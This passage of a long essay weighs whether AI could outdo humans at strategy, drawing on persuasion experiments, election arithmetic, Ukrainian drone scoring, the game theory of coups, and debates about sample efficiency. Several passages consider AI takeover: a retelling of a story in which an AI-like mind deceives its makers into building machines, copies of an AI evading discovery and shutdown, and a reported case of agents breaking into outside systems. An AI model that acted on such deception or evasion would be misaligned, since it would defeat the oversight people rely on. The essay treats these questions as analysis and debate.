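Limiting the AI's speed and length did close the gap. It normally replied with 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to about the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well for both humans and AI, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. So the AI seems to have won by saying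 more, though matching coached champions at their own speed is also impressive.

The researchers also tested whether people would donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with either a canvasser or an AI, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control group gave, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more.

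The effects had mostly faded when the researchers asked the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the conversations about opinions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When they offered participants in the donation study a new £1 bonus, they found no remaining effect from either the canvassers or the AI.

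Canvassers usually work face to face, so typing to strangers may have kept them from using much of their skill. The website also blocked people from pasting in prepared text, which kept out AI-written answers but slowed the human persuaders. All the participants had volunteered for paid surveys.

### Persuading people to act against their own interests

These results do not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which covers only getting people to act against their own self-interest. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they objected to a test in which people gave up £20 for charity, and a £1 donation is an even weaker test. A strong test would be something like getting people to hand their savings to a fraudster, which no ethics committee would allow.

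A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, claims that the prediction is "already being falsified". It cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in debates. The experiment measured opinions, so it has the same limitation. The response also cites suicides linked to chatbots, which are much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant. But these cases became known because they ended badly. Without knowing how many similar conversations did no harm, or what a manipulative person would have achieved with the same people, we can't tell whether AI was better at this than trained humans.

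So nobody has properly tested the prediction, but its underlying assumption that trained people are already close to the limit looks weaker. In typed conversations, the best debaters were much less persuasive than AI, mostly because AI was faster. A defender of the prediction could count slow typing among the minor human limitations that the essay is unsure how to treat, but a fraudster who uses AI will still benefit from its speed.

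It is less clear whether skill at changing opinions helps in getting people to harm themselves. More facts may persuade people about housing policy because they have little reason to resist them, but someone whose savings are at stake has more reason to check the facts or ask a relative. In earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action, and AI's effects on opinions and on actions could be uncorrelated. I expect AI's lead to be smaller when the person has a lot to lose, but the experiments so far are also compatible with a large lead.

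### From survey answers to an election

Survey participants are paid to watch an advertisement and answer questions minutes later, whereas voters watching television may leave the room or forget what they saw. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that an advertisement's effect in the field was about a hundredth of its effect in a survey. For the 2020 races below presidential level, they compared about 1.5 points in surveys with 0.015 points in the field.

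Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided the conversion by using actual votes as the outcome. They ran a randomised field experiment with advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The effect was small, and the estimate was precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

AI conversations might do better, and political campaigns reportedly already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Suppose a campaign persuades 5% of an electorate of 10 million to have such a conversation, and this raises support for its candidate among them by two points on election day. The campaign gains 10,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point overall. Reaching half the electorate would gain a full point, but the campaign would have to get five million people to discuss politics with a chatbot for perhaps 14 minutes each. Both of Hackenburg's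 teams consider this a serious obstacle. Once the AI is persuasive enough, the campaign would probably gain more by finding willing listeners than by improving the AI further.

The other party can also run trials. If each side's chatbot gains it a point, the gains cancel out and the election depends on something else. An opponent can also change which message works best. Hewitt and colleagues point out that the value of advertising a candidate's experience may depend on whether the other side has just attacked it. Campaigns have an advantage over generals here because they can test again next week. Retesting doesn't stop the effects of messages from changing, but it can keep a campaign's knowledge of them fairly current.

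This advantage doesn't extend to choices that a party makes once. A survey can show how voters react to a new position on immigration in the first five minutes, but not how they will feel after the opponent has attacked it for three months, or whether activists will stop volunteering. Kalla and Broockman's first exception suggests that these choices matter, since the other side's contact with voters worked because the candidate had taken unusually unpopular positions.

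If AI persuasion raised a party's chance of winning a close race from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 390 races with it and 390 without it to detect the gain, as with the Army's mock battles. The Cook Political Report, which rates how competitive American elections are, listed 36 House of Representatives seats as toss-ups before the 2022 election. With 36 such races every two years, the comparison would take about 43 years. Researchers could get an answer sooner by comparing vote shares, but the parties would have to assign the AI to their candidates at random, and their opponents would have to avoid changing their campaigns in response.

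## Learning strategy by acting in the real world

Exploration means trying something in order to learn from it. An election campaign that spends $25,000 testing an advertisement nobody likes loses very little and can test another the next week. Few strategists can explore so easily, because a trial may cost too much, reveal their plans to opponents, or end in a failure that rules out a second attempt.

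Losses from experimenting matter less to learners who will face the same choice many times. Suppose a drone unit's usual design hits 30% of its targets, and a new design is equally likely to hit 20% or 36%. The new design's expected hit rate is 28%, so the unit can expect to lose two hits over 100 test flights. If the new design proves better, the unit gains an average of 0.06 hits on each later flight. Since this happens half the time, the test gains 30 hits on average if the unit flies 1,000 more times before the enemy finds a counter, but only 1.5 if it flies 50 more times. A general planning the year's only large offensive has no later attempts that could make up for losses from an experiment.

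Opponents can also learn from a trial. When Ukraine began sending up drones to intercept Russian ones, Russian forces studied the videos on social media. They soon flew their drones higher, repainted them and made them dodge, as Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, wrote for the Lowy Institute in March 2025. Keeping a trial secret usually means making it smaller. Russia declared about 13,000 troops for its Zapad 2025 exercise, after claiming close to 200,000 in 2021. According to RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* (2026), foreign states gain a right to observe exercises of more than 13,000 troops, though a shortage of troops or a real change in tactics could also explain the figure. An exercise that small can't show whether an army can coordinate 200,000 people.

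Irreversibility is the hardest obstacle to work around. If every trial carries a 10% chance of ruin, such as prison or conquest, the chance of lasting ten trials is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

Telling a 60% win rate from a 50% one took 194 cases. To have a 90% chance of surviving that many trials, a learner could accept a risk of ruin of only about one in 1,800 per trial. Survivorship bias also hides the danger. If each trial carried a 10% risk of ruin, about 35% of learners would survive ten trials, and none of them would have experienced ruin.

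### Coups

Coup plotters face all of these obstacles at once. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He concluded that a coup is mostly a coordination game, in which each soldier wants to end up on the side the others join, rather than a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, in which soldiers back the side they prefer.

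Suppose an officer's rewards and punishments are as follows.

| | Coup succeeds | Coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| Officer joins | 10 | −40 |
| Officer stays loyal | −10 | 0 |

If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining is better when 10*p* − 40(1 − *p*) is greater than −10*p*, or when *p* is above two-thirds. The officer's opinion of the government does not affect the choice. If every officer puts the chance at 60%, they all stay loyal and the coup fails, but if a confident broadcast raises their estimate to 70%, they all join and it succeeds.

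The broadcast has to be public. Private letters to each officer would work less well, because no officer would know what the others had read. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows that everyone else knows. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, compares the broadcast to a joke about winning over a hesitant politician by surrounding him with your supporters, so that he thinks the vote is already decided.

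The plotters of the August 1991 coup in Moscow included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so they seemed to have all the force they needed. But the vice-president's hands shook at their televised press conference, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, denounced them from the top of a tank. Army units hesitated, the coup collapsed within three days, and the authorities arrested its leaders.

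Plotters can practise the drive to the radio station, but they can't practise convincing the army that they have already won, because that would reveal the plot. Even sounding out officers is dangerous. If they approach 30 and each has a 3% chance of informing on them, the plot has only a 40% chance of staying secret. Some people do get a second attempt. Jerry Rawlings got his because other soldiers revolted in June 1979, freed him while he was on trial for a failed mutiny in Ghana, and put him in power.

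Singh's theory explains why coups are hard to practise, though the evidence for it is less clear-cut. In one of his own cases, officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that loyalty seems to have mattered more there than messaging. Singh also cites the frequent failure of coups by low-ranking soldiers as evidence, but such soldiers usually command fewer troops as well. Support within the army is a likely confounder, since plotters with more of it can more easily sound confident. Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, thought they depended so much on a few well-placed people that they were "mortal enemies of orderly hypotheses and concepts", in a passage Lawfare quoted during the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey.

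### Drone units in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone units, at the other extreme, can fail and try something else the same day, because a lost drone costs little and usually kills none of its operators. According to The Strategist, an Australian website on security, in 2022 a new battlefield technology in Ukraine lasted about seven months before something replaced it. By early 2025 it lasted four to six weeks. At the 2025 pace, a unit that flew a new design ten times a day would finish 100 test flights in ten days and have 18 to 32 days left to use the result.

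Drone pilots often modify the drones too, in workshops run by their own units. According to Zagorodnyuk, successful changes spread faster through messaging groups and personal contacts than through official channels. The inventors of a mobile drone repair workshop told The Strategist that official certification took nine months, even though they had written the criteria themselves.

Ukraine also awards its military units points for strikes. Soldiers upload video of each strike to Delta, the army's shared battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a government technology programme, check it, according to Averre's *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (2026). Units earn points for verified strikes and spend them on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online market. A unit gets 12 points for killing a Russian soldier and eight for wounding one, according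 to NDTV's *Ukraine's "Call Of Duty" Style War System Rewards Troops For Russian Kills* (2026). The ministry publishes a ranking of units, and by April 2026 about 95% of drone units had joined the system.

The number of scored strikes is very large by the standards of military history. Ukraine recorded about 105,800 drone hits in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, or one every ten seconds. At October's rate, Ukraine would need 19 months to record as many hits as the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day training run.

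The ministry changes the point values as the war changes. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) lists several examples. Points for hitting infantry doubled in September 2025, when Russia was relying more on small assault groups. In April 2026 killing a drone operator became worth twice as much as killing an infantryman, and in December the ministry offered air defence units five times the usual points for shooting down jet-powered attack drones. Since March 2026 units have also earned extra points for new ways of using unmanned systems. These points reward exploration, much like the bonuses developers use to make game-playing programs try unfamiliar moves.

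Allies also want the recordings. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform holds about five million labeled battlefield images. Britain gained access in August 2026 and Denmark in November. Of 92 British companies that applied, 12 got places. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*, reports that these 12 companies train their models inside the Ukrainian system, so the data never leaves it. Ukraine also set up a separate platform with the American company Palantir, where Ukrainian manufacturers can train and check their algorithms, according to Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*.

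### Why the scores teach tactics

A model trained on labelled images learns to recognise a tank under a tree. Ukraine's defence ministry says its systems help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). This is useful, but the labels don't show whether attacking the tank was a good use of the drone, or whether the brigade should have been defending that town at all.

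The points come closer to strategy, because somebody has to decide what each target is worth, but they don't show whether that decision was right. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026) reports that the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in April 2026 that raising the points for infantry had "paid off". The ministry counted more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded that March. But units will usually do more of whatever earns more points, so the figure doesn't show whether the same drones would have done more good against supply trucks. Units also can't film attacks that their presence deterred.

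The ministry could run a fairer test by raising a price for half the brigades, chosen at random, and comparing how much ground each half lost over the next three months. Even then, there would be few brigades to compare, and a Russian unit that met stiffer resistance from one brigade might instead attack a neighboring brigade in the other half, adding to the ground that half lost.

Ukraine's drone hits do seem to have affected the course of the war. They more than doubled during 2026, while the Russian advance nearly stopped, and CFR's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* gives much of the credit to Ukraine's fast-moving drone industry. This could well be correct, but in the same months Ukraine also restricted Russia's use of Starlink and spent months attacking supply routes. All the hits also belong to one war, so they amount to a single case for learning why the advance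 nearly stopped.

Armies can also learn tactics well while learning strategy badly. Ryan, in *Russia's Adaptation Advantage* (2024), judged that Ukraine was better at improving on the battlefield and Russia better at strategic adaptation, such as redirecting its industry. RUSI's more recent analysis finds that Russia changes its tactics and technology quickly but its organisation very slowly, so its local successes do not become decisive. RUSI attributes this to a political system that treats initiative by junior commanders as a threat and punishes officers who report bad news. More drone footage would not fix this, because the problem is how the army handles lessons after someone has learned them.

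### The speed-limit argument

Narayanan and Kapoor think society limits how fast AI can learn from action. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give the example of self-driving cars, where safety concerns stretched the loop of driving, collecting data and improving the software over two decades. Learning about economic policy or new drugs also requires experiments on people, and they think societies probably will not, and should not, let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

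Measuring rare outcomes in the real world can take years. American roads see about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To be 95% confident that a car is no more deadly than that, its makers would need about 250 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 11 years to cover that distance.

The public can also end the experiment. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, abandoned the robotaxi business the following year.

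Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong where the people harmed by the trials can stop them, and weaker where they can't or where stopping would be worse. Ukraine tolerates thousands of failures because losing the war would be worse, and its drones changed more in four years than driverless cars did in ten. Someone who doesn't care about harming strangers, and whom nobody has noticed, has no regulator to satisfy either. Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside, so Ukraine doesn't refute them, but it does suggest that the speed limit depends on who is harmed by failures and who is watching the trials.

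### Pooling, small trials and other people's failures

Copies of the same program can share what they learn. A fleet of 5,000 cars running the same software would cover the 250 million miles in under three months, but getting permission to put that many unproven cars on the road is difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what organisations know is unwritten and that firms are reluctant to share sensitive data, so each sector, and sometimes each firm, may have to go through the loop separately. Ukraine's locked platform partly addresses the reluctance to share data, since companies can learn from the data without possessing it.

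Pooling does less to prevent ruin. Suppose ten copies of an AI system each try something with a 10% chance of being discovered, and people shut them all down if they discover one. The chance that the group survives is again 35%, though it will have learned from ten trials in the time of one. A visible failure can also bring a response that affects more than the agents responsible. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after discovering that its agents had broken into outside computer systems.

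States also pool their experience. Ryan's *Adaptation War* (2025), written for the Washington think tank SCSP, describes Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as sharing lessons from the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. China can therefore learn about drone warfare without fighting, but those lessons will fit Ukraine's open fields better than the sea around Taiwan. The report recommends that the United States, too, adapt its lessons from Ukraine before applying them in the Pacific.

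Another reply is that plenty of strategic skill can be practised on a small scale, where mistakes do little harm. A company that haggles with 100 suppliers a day could find out in under seven months whether a tougher opening offer raises its success rate from 50% to 52%. This is real practice at bargaining, including against people who bluff. But most of those suppliers will never learn what the company offered the others. A foreign minister, by contrast, negotiates for years with the same few governments, which use each offer to judge what to expect from the next.

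Governments also run small trials on one another. In September 2025 nineteen Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and several NATO members sent aircraft in response, at a cost far above that of the drones. Whether or not Moscow intended a test, it could see how quickly the alliance reacted and with what, while NATO learned about its own weaknesses. But the incident is a poor guide to how NATO would respond to several hundred drones or an invasion, which is what an attacker would most want to know.

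People can also learn from other people's failures, though any record of others' choices has limits. The soldiers who attempted a coup in Turkey in July 2016 seized the state broadcaster and made a presenter read out their statement, as Singh's theory and many earlier coups would suggest. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private television channel by video call, on a phone that the presenter held up to the camera, and urged people to take to the streets. The coup had failed by morning. Future plotters can learn to cut off the phones, but governments have studied the same night, and Turkey's went on to dismiss or arrest tens of thousands of people.

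## Whether better reasoning can make up for few cases

A person can conclude from Turkey's failed coup alone, without seeing 194 of them, that plotters should cut off the phones, because everybody already knows what a president can do with a phone. The argument from scarcity is based on the number of cases, but learners differ in how much they learn from each one. A learner with high sample efficiency needs few cases to reach a given level of skill.

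People learn Go from far fewer games than AlphaGo Zero did. A professional who played ten games a day for 20 years would have played 73,000, whereas the program played about 2.4 million before it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Perhaps the most serious reply to the argument from scarcity is that a future AI could learn more efficiently than people by a similar margin. It would learn more from each war than any historian has, and it would use knowledge from other fields.

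### The alien message

Yudkowsky's 2008 story "That Alien Message" argues that such a gap is possible. It takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The timing is regular only when seen from Earth. Scientists treat the changes as ones and zeros. After about five hours the sequence nearly repeats, so they arrange it in rows. After seven weeks they have a complete grid, and the stars stop changing.

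They then have ten years to think before the next grid arrives. To test their theories, they show bright students the first 32 of the 256 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the rest. Two theories survive. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, and the other as a cellular automaton, in which cells change according to fixed rules. In the second grid the objects have moved slightly, which fits the picture theory and none of the leading automaton theories. The scientists have to make a major correction to their physics after the third grid, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

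Millennia later the humans realise that the senders are rather dim beings trying to teach them a word for "rock". They work out the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet, and persuade a stranger there to mix some vials whose contents assemble into tiny machines. This takes the humans half a billion years, which is only three days for the senders. The humans represent an AI and the senders represent us.

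Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from given data, but he thinks people fall far short of it. On average, a yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. At that rate, the results of 95 wars could in principle single out one theory from 2⁹⁵, or about 40 billion billion billion, provided every theory predicted each result with certainty.

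The scientists in the story have much better data than historians do, though. The same simple laws produced every grid, and chance played no part. Even so, after a whole civilisation had thought for ten years, two theories remained, and the scientists needed a second grid to choose between them. Deceiving the senders is the part of the story that most resembles strategy, and it works without rehearsal. Yudkowsky gives no reason to expect the deception to work except that the humans were clever and had a very long time to prepare.

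Historians can be short of evidence because there are too few cases, because the cases fit several explanations equally well, or because chance partly decides the outcomes. Better reasoning helps most when the problem is too few cases.

### Breaking a war into parts

One way to cope with having few wars to learn from is to study their parts. Wars and political contests involve logistics, engineering, bargaining and psychology, each of which has plentiful data of its own. In 1982 Britain set out to retake the Falkland Islands, 8,000 miles from home, and its air force planned the longest bombing raid yet flown. Planners knew from ordinary flights how much fuel their aircraft burned, so they could work out that one bomber would need eleven tankers to support it. The bomber reached the islands. Neither side had comparable data on the other's government. Argentina's rulers had invaded believing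 that Britain would not fight, and British ministers had not expected an invasion until a few days before it happened.

Suppose a plan has four steps and fails if any of them fails. Each step has worked in 90% of 400 attempts in other settings, so a planner knows its success rate to within about 1.5 points. If the steps fail independently, the plan's chance of success is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

with a standard error of about two points. Learning this from the plan itself would take about 470 complete attempts, and the planner has made none.

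But a single informer could ruin all four steps at once. The plan would work 90% of the time if the steps always failed together, and 60% of the time if no two ever did. More data on the separate steps can't narrow this range, because only attempts that combine the steps show how often they fail together. An opponent will also look for the weakest step and attack it, so a success rate measured without an opponent may be too high.

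### Ten cases and a theory

A strategist can combine a few cases with background knowledge. Suppose a general finds ten past wars that closely resemble the one at hand, and wants to know how often the side in the same position wins. If the true rate is about half, the standard error from ten cases is

√(0.25/10) ≈ 16 points

The general also has a theory, drawn from other wars and other fields, that predicts the rate. If the theory deserves as much weight as 100 further cases, the best estimate is

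(10 × rate in the ten wars + 100 × rate from the theory) / 110

and its standard error falls to √(0.25/110), or about 5 points. This is a huge gain, equivalent to almost two centuries of wars at the historical pace.

If the theory is wrong by 15 points, however, the combined estimate will be off by 100/110 of that, or almost 14 points. That is still slightly better than using the ten cases alone, but it is dangerous because the general believes the error is about 5 points. If the true chance of winning is 45% and the theory predicts 60%, the combined estimate will be about 59%, and the general will attack with some confidence. New cases would correct the mistake slowly, and after 100 relevant wars the estimate would still be off by 7.5 points.

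A general who gave the same theory the weight of only ten cases would immediately take on 7.5 points of the mistake. So the benefit depends on knowing how far to trust the theory. A better reasoner has an advantage here, because it can test the theory's assumptions where data is plentiful. A theory of bluffing that fails in thousands of business negotiations should count for little in a nuclear crisis. Success in those negotiations would be weaker evidence for the theory than failure would be against it, since a foreign minister may not bluff as a supplier does.

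### Explanations that fit the same record

Yudkowsky also claimed in the story that a superintelligence watching a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple. A computational physicist who writes as titotal disputed this. The first few frames would rule out an enormous number of possible worlds, and might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions. But frame 21 would add almost nothing to the first 20, much as another book on a war adds little to the hundred already read.

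More importantly, the frames fit too many theories. Two apples that fall side by side do not visibly move towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory that masses attract. In fact they do attract, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. The video would look the same if the camera were on an accelerating spaceship. To measure the attraction, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out the wind. (The apple and the blade of grass in titotal's own illustrations came from computer graphics, so neither theory of gravity had produced them.)

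Yudkowsky had said only that relativity would be one of the hypotheses the AI was considering, and he may be right. Reasoning can produce explanations, but choosing between them takes data that they predict differently. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, points out that particle physicists have ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that being superintelligent would help them drastically, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.

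Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* is more optimistic. It argues that a sample-efficient way of learning designed by AI inside a data centre would very likely work on real-world tasks too, just as human learning evolved for hunting on the savanna but also works for string theory. The example supports the claim that a way of learning can transfer to a new field, but it also illustrates the physicists' problem, since no experiment has yet confirmed string theory.

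The Cuban missile crisis poses the same problem, because Robert Kennedy made his threat and his concession in one conversation. A better reasoner might have worked out sooner which Soviet records to look for, or which other crises involved only a threat or only a concession, but would not have been able to tell from the conversation alone which of the two mattered. Reasoning alone would not have revealed the fourth payoff in Cui and Du's game either, because nobody had ever observed it.

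### Chance and the distant future

Chance limits what even a perfect reasoner can learn from outcomes. Suppose one theory says that the side with the larger economy wins 60% of wars, and another says 50%. Each win by the larger economy multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each loss multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. With 57 wins in 95 wars, the odds change by a factor of

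1.2⁵⁷ × 0.8³⁸ ≈ 6.8

Probability theory gives this answer exactly, and no reasoner, however intelligent, can learn more from a list of winners. Better reasoning helps only if it uses more of the record, such as how each war was won.

Chance also limits how far ahead anyone can plan. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only 2 × log₂(10), or about 6.6 days. Barak and Edelman make a similar argument about strategy in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect AI to excel at work that others can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. A ten-year national strategy is much harder to judge before it has run its course. Over such long periods, they argue, sophisticated predictions become no better than simple rules of thumb, so extra intelligence brings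 diminishing returns. They think a long-term AI planner would be competing against people with their own AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt it would have a large advantage.

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, heads of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, and members of parliament 0.7. Barak and Edelman argue that if the skill these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average.

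That expectation is too high. Suppose success as a chief executive depended equally on four unrelated traits, including intelligence and charisma. People in the top 0.1% overall would then average only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though more of it would always help. The Swedish figures still suggest that intelligence matters less for leaders than for doctors, at least for getting the job. They can't show what an intelligence far outside the human range would add. A reader of the essay objected that scientists often pursue long programmes, while many politicians think mainly about the next election.

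A strategist doesn't always need to see far ahead. A company that could foresee only the next month, but used that foresight to grow 1% a month faster than an equally large rival, would be 3.3 times the rival's size after ten years. Barak and Edelman could reply that the rival would use short-term AI too. That reply holds if people can act on the AI's advice as quickly as an AI could act alone. In the persuasion experiments, AI's lead over the debaters came mostly from its speed.

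Nobody knows how soon extra skill stops improving political predictions, and the estimates of the limits of forecasting were rough guesses. Barak and Edelman present their claims as more likely true than false, which seems a reasonable level of confidence.

### Positions that skill cannot save

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that even perfect knowledge does not guarantee a win. An ordinary chess player could beat an AI a hundred times smarter than people at everything if the AI started with only a king and pawns, and he thinks great StarCraft players would probably beat it if it started 30 seconds late. A lone AI trying to conquer the world would be in a far worse position, because humanity starts with nearly all the resources.

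Some positions are surely hopeless, but it is hard to tell which ones. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men, in front of an army of thousands. He had horses and steel, and an epidemic and a civil war had just weakened the empire. Four years earlier Pánfilo de Narváez had marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Pizarro is much more famous, so people who argue from famous conquests will overestimate what a small force can do.

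Readers made two good replies to Hoel. They said that a planner who can't predict the weather may still find a plan that works in any weather, and that people might hand an AI control of more and more decisions, so it would not start from a weak position. Hoel's argument also concerns a single agent with almost no resources. An AI that advised a government would have an army and a treasury behind it, and might be a superb strategist even if it advised against fighting.

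### What intelligence can work around

Amodei asks how much extra intelligence would help, much as economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to production. It can add little when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system: the speed of the outside world, a shortage of data, systems that are inherently unpredictable, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. All five affect strategy. For example, a planner that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for Moscow to reply.

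He thinks some of these limits weaken with time because intelligence can find ways around them, for example by building better instruments to collect the missing data. He assumes an AI that respects human constraints, but a ruthless government or a badly behaved AI would respect fewer of them.

Amodei also suggests ways to judge how much intelligence matters in a field. In biology, the same few people often make several of the great discoveries, and many discoveries could have come years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

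Repeated success is a poor test of a general's skill, because if 1,000 generals each fought five battles with an even chance of winning, about 31 would win all five by luck. The timing of discoveries is more useful for judging whether better reasoning can make up for few cases. The German breakthrough of March 1918 relied on new methods but used weapons much like those of earlier failed attacks, so a better reasoner might have found the methods sooner. But the armies developed them by trying things at the front, so the breakthrough is also an example of how much trials can teach.

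*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. Somebody could do the same for strategy by asking TypewriterLM, or a stronger model with the same 1913 cutoff, how to break through a line of trenches. But some officers had recommended dispersed attacks before 1914, so a good answer might come from their manuals rather than from reasoning.
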